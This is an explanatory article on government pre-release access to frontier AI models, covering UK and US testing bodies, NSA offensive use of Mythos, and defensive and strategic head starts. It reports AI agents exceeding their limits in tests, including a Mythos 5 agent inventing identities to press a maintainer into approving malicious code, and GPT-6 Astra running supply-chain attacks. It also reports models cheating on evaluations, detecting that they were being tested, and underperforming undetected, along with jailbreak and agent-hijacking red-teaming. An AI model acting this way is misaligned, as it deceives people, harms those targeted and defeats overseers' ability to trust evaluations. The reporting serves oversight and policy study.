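# Government access to AI models before release: safety testing and strategic advantage

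## What early government access is and who has it

Pre-release access is a government's use of an AI model before the developer offers it to the public or to ordinary customers. In the United States and the United Kingdom, leading AI companies have agreed to let government testers examine new models for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A government may also want a new model for its intelligence services or armed forces, and its ministers may prefer that domestic firms get it first. The same access can serve all of these purposes, which makes such arrangements hard to design and hard for outsiders to judge.

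A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic, a US AI company, had trained Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which many organisations use to run firewalls. The bug let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the search took only a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability, about a thousand runs and under $20,000. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, who fixed the bug.

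If a spy agency had run that search first, it would have found the same bug for the same money and could have kept it secret. It could then have used the bug to knock out other people's firewalls until somebody else found it, and nobody had found it in the previous 27 years.

Security specialists call a flaw like this, unknown to the people who could fix it, a zero-day. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of turning it into a crash, a theft or control of the machine. Mythos Preview writes exploits as well as finding flaws. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and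 add that the gains that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer cannot build the first ability without the second.

### Testing a model and using it

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Like every trained model, it consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer. Most developers keep the weights of their best models private and answer users' requests over a network, so they can record what users ask and cut a user off. They also add safeguards, which are training and filters that make the model refuse harmful requests. Government testers often receive a version with fewer safeguards, because a refusal shows that the safeguards work but not what the model could do for someone who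 got past them.

Evaluation access is access for measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Operational access lets an agency use the model in its own missions. The same software can serve both purposes, as a recent British test shows. From 10 to 13 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute tested the model against a simulated company network that had been hardened over five months and had no deliberately planted way in. The model broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. There were no live defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also warns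 that the results do not describe the public version, where the safeguards are on. Even so, for four days a government office had a tool that most hacking units would have wanted to use. The access was for evaluation because the network was simulated and the staff wanted to measure the model's abilities. If they had used the same model against a real foreign ministry, the access would have been operational.

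The measurement is useful both to officials concerned with a model's risks and to those who might use its capabilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". An offensive cyber unit would want much the same capability. So when a testing body confirms that a model has crossed a danger threshold, as UK AISI did for this model, it also tells its own government that the model is worth having.

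### Defensive and offensive head starts

A defensive head start gives chosen defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before others have the model. An offensive head start gives a state time to use the model against others who lack it or do not know what it can do.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview. It gave the model to a group of launch partners that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues expect models of this kind to favour defenders eventually, as happened with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers too when they were new, but are now a routine part of securing open-source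 code. In the short term, though, attackers could gain the most if AI companies release models carelessly. Giving defenders access first only works if others are excluded, because a release to everybody on the same day would let attackers and defenders examine the same code at the same time. Executive Order 14409 has since brought terms for this practice into US policy. It uses "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, and "trusted partners" for the organisations that receive one before general release.

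Early access makes the organisations that have it safer, because they end up with fewer security holes. The benefit to everyone else depends on what those organisations fix. A repair to the Linux kernel or a web browser protects everyone who installs the update, while a bank that scans its own internal systems protects only itself. Rival banks without access, and banks in countries with no partner in the scheme, are left with the holes they already had. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that organisations with Mythos Preview were using it predominantly on their own environments, so a good part of the early benefit probably stayed with them.

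Outsiders who are slow to update can even be worse off after others fix a flaw than when nobody knew about it. Attackers can see from a published patch where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview can turn flaws that are known but not yet widely patched into working exploits.

A country that repairs its own networks first can attack others with less fear of retaliation in kind, and a rival government has no obvious way to tell whether the repairs are purely defensive. The people who run early-access programs don't always separate defense from strategic advantage either. In its announcement of Project Glasswing, Anthropic cited the new cyber abilities as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

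Both kinds of head start are temporary, and one limit on how long they last is the progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the later jump made by Mythos Preview.

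Patching has been slow. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. ProPublica reported that most of a set of flaws Mythos had found in Microsoft's products were still unpatched in mid-May. If that pace is typical, a six-month head start for defenders can end with many flaws still unpatched, and anyone who knows of one could try to exploit it.

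### The bodies involved

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The statement also includes assessing adversaries' AI systems and working with the Defense Department and the intelligence community among CAISI's tasks.

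UK AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It is not an intelligence agency, but it draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's technical authority for cyber security, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and also protects US national security systems, so it has reasons both to exploit software flaws and to get them fixed. It was using Mythos Preview by April 2026. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agency later began to explore offensive uses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a purely defensive agency in the Department of Homeland Security,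 waited longer for access. It helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as banks and power plants defend themselves. Axios found that CISA had no access to the model in April, when some other agencies were already using it. In June, Defense One (2026) cited a report from the previous week that CISA would get access soon.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It is a regulator with no intelligence or military arm. The Act lets it demand access to a model, whereas CAISI and UK AISI have mostly relied on developers' consent.

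### How governments came to have access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It gradually released larger versions until November. The company and the researchers it chose to share the model with had something of a head start, but governments had no formal role in the process.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join this agreement. The British hosts' summary described "state-led testing" of new models before release, but the agreed text is weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, before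 and after deployment, and plan to share results with other countries where this can be done safely. National security was already first on the list of risks to test for. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and it had begun pre-deployment tests by February 2024.

The American agreements followed in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the institute, CAISI's predecessor, would receive major new models before and after public release. The stated purpose was to study capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and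 OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

Defence and intelligence agencies joined the American effort within three months of the first agreements. On 20 November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, from the health department. Their joint research was to cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as "conventional military capabilities". One declared aim was to maintain American leadership in AI. This strategic interest predates the renamings that came next, since the taskforce was set up under the Biden administration, while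 the institute still had "safety" in its name.

Britain was the first to rename its institute, replacing "safety" with "security" in February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work would not change, and the government announced a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, read that partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. That reading goes further than the announcement, which described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI. The worry is still reasonable, because the ministry can use what its laboratory learns about a model's capabilities.

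The US institute became CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The purposes had shifted since 2024 and now included a clear understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition", as well as voluntary product improvements, which had been a purpose before.

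By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many were done before release. The agreements support testing in classified environments, but the number of evaluations done there is not public. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, which had grown to more than ten agencies. An NSA specialist could therefore work on an unreleased model without safeguards under an agreement signed by a standards agency. The announcement does not say what the specialist may share with the NSA.

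## What safety testing before release has found and changed

Government testers have found serious weaknesses in frontier models and their safeguards. Developers have fixed many of these weaknesses, in one case within a business day. No government test is known to have delayed a release. Much of the best-documented work depended more on deep access and patience than on state secrets, so a good private evaluator might have done some of it.

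### What a government tester can add

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs experts to check the model's answers. Those experts mostly work for governments, and they may not share what they know. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier, a program that identifies conversations that look like nuclear misuse. Anthropic then used it on real traffic to Claude, its family of models, and early data suggested that it worked well. Anthropic describes the project as combining government expertise with industry's technical ability, and it is the clearest case of a state supplying something that a company could not have bought.

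Cyber security is different because many people outside government break into networks professionally. UK AISI worked with a private security firm, SpecterOps, to build Zero Energy, the simulated network from its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin. An agency close to the intelligence services can add current knowledge of which targets hostile states want and how they go after them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the company's government testers with expertise in intelligence analysis and in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how.

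A secure facility lets testers use that kind of knowledge without revealing it to the developer. CAISI's agreements allow for this, but its public reports have stopped, so outsiders have little basis for judging the results.

OpenAI, which wants a single national regime, argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because this requires expertise, resources and access that no US state can fully replicate. That is a reason to prefer federal testing to testing by states such as California, but it does not show that a federal tester would do better than a private one.

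A government tester earns nothing from a model's sales, whereas the developer does, and a private evaluator may want the developer's goodwill to win its next contract. Government testers are still only partly independent, since CAISI and UK AISI have mostly tested with developers' consent and need their goodwill to get access to the next model. Both institutes also keep their own governments informed. In 2025, UK AISI said its safeguards work was meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

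### The safeguards work of 2025

The best evidence that access leads to repairs comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. CAISI's team then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which someone tricks the agent into following the wrong instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

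CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, which helped it find the flaws. But it carried out the attack on the released product, so users were exposed to the flaws until CAISI found them.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Each time they attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

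The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, and retrain the filters. By the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many warnings. An ordinary user who tried these methods would probably have lost their account before finding one.

The testers had help that no real attacker would get. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turned off the system that bans accounts. The company acknowledges that some of the failures they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

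Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and continued testing afterwards. Most of the weaknesses they found involved disguising a harmful request so that the filters missed it. One universal jailbreak worked well enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, instead of patching only that jailbreak. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took.

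All of these accounts come from people with an interest in the partnership looking good. NIST, CAISI's parent body, reported concrete security improvements that same month, but it cited the two companies' own posts as evidence. Neither company published success rates for attacks before and after the changes. Still, the accounts are specific, and companies do not usually volunteer that outsiders could have taken over their customers' sessions. The repairs can't be assumed to be final, however, because in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

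Little of the work described in these accounts seems to have required classified knowledge. Private researchers also know how to chain software flaws together and disguise a request, but the institutes had unusual access, staff who understood both security and machine learning, and months to do the testing.

### UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026

In 2026 the most informative public results came from Britain, and they were mostly about models' ability to hack into computers. The first came in April, when the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

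The institute also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system.

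AISI calls this a pre-deployment test, which is fair in the sense that the general public did not have access to the model. But the results came out only after Anthropic had decided against a general release.

UK AISI's July test went wrong when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

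In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

Nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the prompt explains only part of what happened. The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour.

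Mythos 5 was already on the market by then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had written about its release the month before. The test therefore counts as monitoring after release, although the institute used an unfiltered version that customers could not buy.

The incident shaped UK AISI's next test, which took place before release and examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way. This time another AI system simulated the entire environment, so the model's actions could not reach a real person. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its permitted limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive developers, much as Mythos 5 had. It ran supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely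 on, in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day of release, gives a different impression. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

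Both results can be right, because ordinary coding work gives a model far fewer reasons to attack anybody than a hard hacking exercise does, and UK AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attempts. But the institute's result would matter more than OpenAI's to a customer who wanted the model for security work, and it is the best example so far of what an independent tester adds.

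The December report covered Zero Energy, where both GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke into the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models did what the institute called original security research, which it had not seen in its simulations before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools.

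The GPT-6.2 Astra runs ended on 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch, on 17 November, so the runs finished shortly before release. The timing of the GPT-6 Astra runs is less clear, and that model had been public for two months by November.

### Which findings changed anything

The 2025 findings led OpenAI and Anthropic to change their products, and both companies have described the findings and the changes. The nuclear classifier would not exist in its present form without the NNSA. Changes that followed from the 2026 cyber tests are much harder to find.

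GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to showing that government testing changed a release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement to the Guardian that UK AISI tested a pre-deployment version, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted more. OpenAI did not say that the testing led to these measures. It had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security in September, so it had its own reasons to be strict with the successor.

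No public account links the April result to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra behaved worryingly in the simulations, but OpenAI still released it on 3 September. OpenAI may have made changes in response, but none has been publicly linked to the finding.

The July incident had its clearest effect on UK AISI itself, which promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block a running agent, and checks that tasks can be solved as their designers intend. AISI reported on its security changes on 1 October and later that month published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

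All known delays originated with the developers. In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on its preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's own testing.

A government finding may have delayed a model without the public knowing, since companies don't have to explain their launch dates. But such cases are probably rare. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester can't block a release. The developer has usually tested the model for longer, and the launch may be only days away when an outside team gets a nearly finished version. An agreement could partly address this by having the developer write down, before testing starts, which results would make it postpone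 the release.

A test can be useful to other people even if it doesn't change the model. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The results also gave outside support to OpenAI's Critical rating, which the public would otherwise have had to take on trust. But these benefits depend little on testing before release. Defenders outside government got the warning two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, when the institute published its report.

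### What the tests can miss

Time is the most obvious constraint on testing. The work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted more than three months, whereas the GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy took four days. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 collaboration that ongoing work can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before deployment. A tester may also get no time with a model at all, as when Mythos 5.1 was withheld from UK AISI.

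A model can also change after it is tested. After its April report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It completed both simulations, including Cooling Tower, which it solved in three of ten attempts according to The Decoder. In the April test, the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computing in Cooling Tower and never properly reached the industrial part, so the institute had warned against concluding that industrial control systems were beyond it.

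Scores also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. The institute capped each April run at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker who used more tokens could expect to get further. This is one reason the institute describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by Thesis9.

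A harder problem is that models may work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this could behave better while people are watching. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

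Cheating on a test can make a model look more capable than it is, while holding back will make it look less capable. OpenAI found that when it told GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. The company reports no sign of the model doing this without being told to. But a government tester with less access than OpenAI would probably have missed the underperformance too.

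UK AISI has responded by reading transcripts of what agents do as well as counting their successes, and it has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. Neither approach is conclusive. After the July incident, its staff could not tell for certain whether Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people, even with the full record of the runs.

A high benchmark score is weak evidence of how much harm a model will cause. Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This does not prove the benchmarks wrong, since OpenAI's safeguards may have worked or attackers may have been slow to adopt the model.

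Zero Energy was meant to narrow that gap, since the institute had acknowledged in April that simulations without defences were becoming too easy to reveal differences between the best models. The result is more convincing than the April one, but the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the institute could not learn whether the models would have escaped detection.

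*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, puts the model's success rate on evasion tasks at 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas UK AISI saw the same model break into a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". The set-up error in Zero Energy could also account for some of the difference, since it put the models in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. UK AISI plans to run the next version from starting points both outside and inside the network, which should help to settle the question.

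The British government has tried frontier models on live work as well as in simulations. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study on its website, covers their use in government cyber defence. Such a trial gives better evidence of what a model can do in practice than any simulated network, but officials are then using the model as well as measuring it.

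## How early access becomes an intelligence, military or economic head start

A state can turn early access to a model into an advantage in four main ways. Its agencies can use the model in operations, learn from it what rivals will soon be able to do, and have tools and trained staff ready before anyone else has started. Officials can also steer early access towards chosen firms.

Thirty days of early access gives the US government little extra advantage in general AI ability, because American developers are already thought to be much more than a month ahead of Chinese ones. The advantage can be much larger if an agency uses the month to find a way into a foreign network and keeps that access afterward.

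### Using the model: the Mythos case

An agency with a strong hacking model can search the software its targets run for zero-days and write exploits before the software's makers know such a search is possible. Intruders who get into a network usually try to create other ways back in, so patching the original hole doesn't necessarily get rid of them. The advantage can therefore last well beyond the model's release.

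The best-documented example is the NSA's use of Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 11 named launch partners, none of them a government agency. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations that also got the model. Axios put the total at around 40, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50 initial partners, which fits the original announcement better. Anthropic also disclosed that it was talking to US officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities".

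Later in April, two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one of them said the agency was among the unnamed organisations. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model.

CISA, the defensive agency, had received only a briefing from Anthropic on what Mythos Preview could do. Nobody has publicly explained why it was left out. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. The agency may have been slow to ask for access because of these losses.

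In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations with help from about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, attributes the report to two people familiar with the arrangement, who thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The engineers were helping the agency use the model and adapt it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. According to TechRepublic, the agency started with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and only then explored offensive uses.

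CISA got full access around the same time, two months after the launch partners. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) adds that the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model. By July, CISA was running Mythos on federal code to find flaws before foreign spies and criminals could, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026).

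The NSA's own access proved fragile. On 12 June, the Trump administration used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor model, and a week later some NSA analysts learned that they would lose it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) also traces a much-repeated claim from that month. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses. An unnamed official told the Associated Press only that the model had found flaws within hours, which, as *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*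 (Constantin, 2026) points out, is different from exploiting them.

The most detailed later account is an August New York Times article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the US military's defences and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

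Anthropic has confirmed only Glasswing itself, the talks with officials, and the defensive results. As of early June, neither the company nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement the Financial Times described, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). The evidence that the NSA uses the model therefore comes from unnamed sources, but so many have spoken to different newspapers that there is little reason to doubt it. The reports of offensive work are also credible, since the Financial Times and the New York Times broadly agree.

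It is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos to break into a real foreign network. The New York Times describes tests of the model's potential to hack highly protected foreign networks, which could mean attacking laboratory copies or probing the networks themselves. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the Anthropic engineers were involved in live operations. No public account describes any limits Anthropic placed on the work.

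### Why the NSA and Anthropic wanted this

Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official who had recently left government told the New York Times that ending the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The Financial Times's sources gave a similar reason for the offensive work, saying that America's adversaries would surely use such models too, so it was important to get ahead early.

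Anthropic has not publicly explained the offensive work. Its April statement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI would justify it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* suggests that the company probably sees no conflict with its values. Anthropic's stated limits concern mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so they don't rule out hacking a foreign ministry.

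The engineers' presence inside the NSA seems to have precedent. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that cleared contractors have always worked alongside the operators in offensive cyber programs. But these engineers came from a company that was withholding the model from the public because it was too dangerous, which makes the arrangement harder to explain to customers and foreign governments.

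None of this shows that a testing body passed its access on to an intelligence agency. Anthropic appears to have supplied the NSA directly, while CAISI reportedly tested the model separately. Testing and intelligence work look more closely linked in Britain, where the NSA's counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios. Their purpose may be purely defensive, since GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre. But a testing body that supplies a model to intelligence agencies gives them a route to operational access, even if they use it only for defence.

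### Learning what rivals will soon have

Testing today's best model helps a government predict what other models will soon be able to do. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. An agency that has already worked with Mythos Preview knows roughly what hostile hackers will be able to do by then, and can start by fixing the systems that such a model breaks most easily.

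A government with early access can also estimate which of its secret exploits are about to lose their value. A model that found the OpenBSD bug so cheaply will probably also find some of the flaws that intelligence agencies rely on. An agency that expects this has a reason to use those flaws soon.

A government can gain this kind of advantage from the same measurements that a safety tester makes. It doesn't need operational access, so a rule against running the model on foreign targets wouldn't prevent it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying it was the government's duty to test every model "to see where the frontier of tech is", which could describe a safety test or an intelligence assessment.

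The NSA wants access to all AI models and is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies are participating.

The forecast depends on knowing how far behind the rival is, and estimates vary. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking. Arena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so Kimi's result is weak evidence of hacking ability. Still, plans that assume an eight-month gap should allow for a much shorter one.

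Governments can also share this kind of foresight. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly warned that frontier AI could sharply change the cyber threat within months. Warning the public reduces the agencies' advantage, but it lets hospitals and power companies prepare too.

### Preparing tools and staff

An organisation usually can't make full use of a new model straight away, because its staff have to learn what the model does well and its engineers have to build a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. The harness that Anthropic developed for Glasswing's partners maps a body of code, runs several AI agents to scan it, sorts what they find and writes reports. An intelligence agency could build an equivalent for foreign networks while it has the model to itself.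 It would then already be using the model when other users start learning how to use it at release. Much of the preparation will also carry over to the next model.

The NSA had the developer's engineers on site to adapt the model for it. CISA got access later, and had a depleted staff and no clear instructions from the White House. Giving both agencies the model on the same day would have narrowed the gap between them but probably not closed it.

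Fast adoption can provide some of the same advantage as early access. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. An organisation that can adopt models this quickly loses little by waiting for the launch, unless the public version refuses tasks the organisation needs it to do.

### What 30 days is worth

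Under Executive Order 14409, the government asks participating developers for access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. The value of that month can be roughly estimated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

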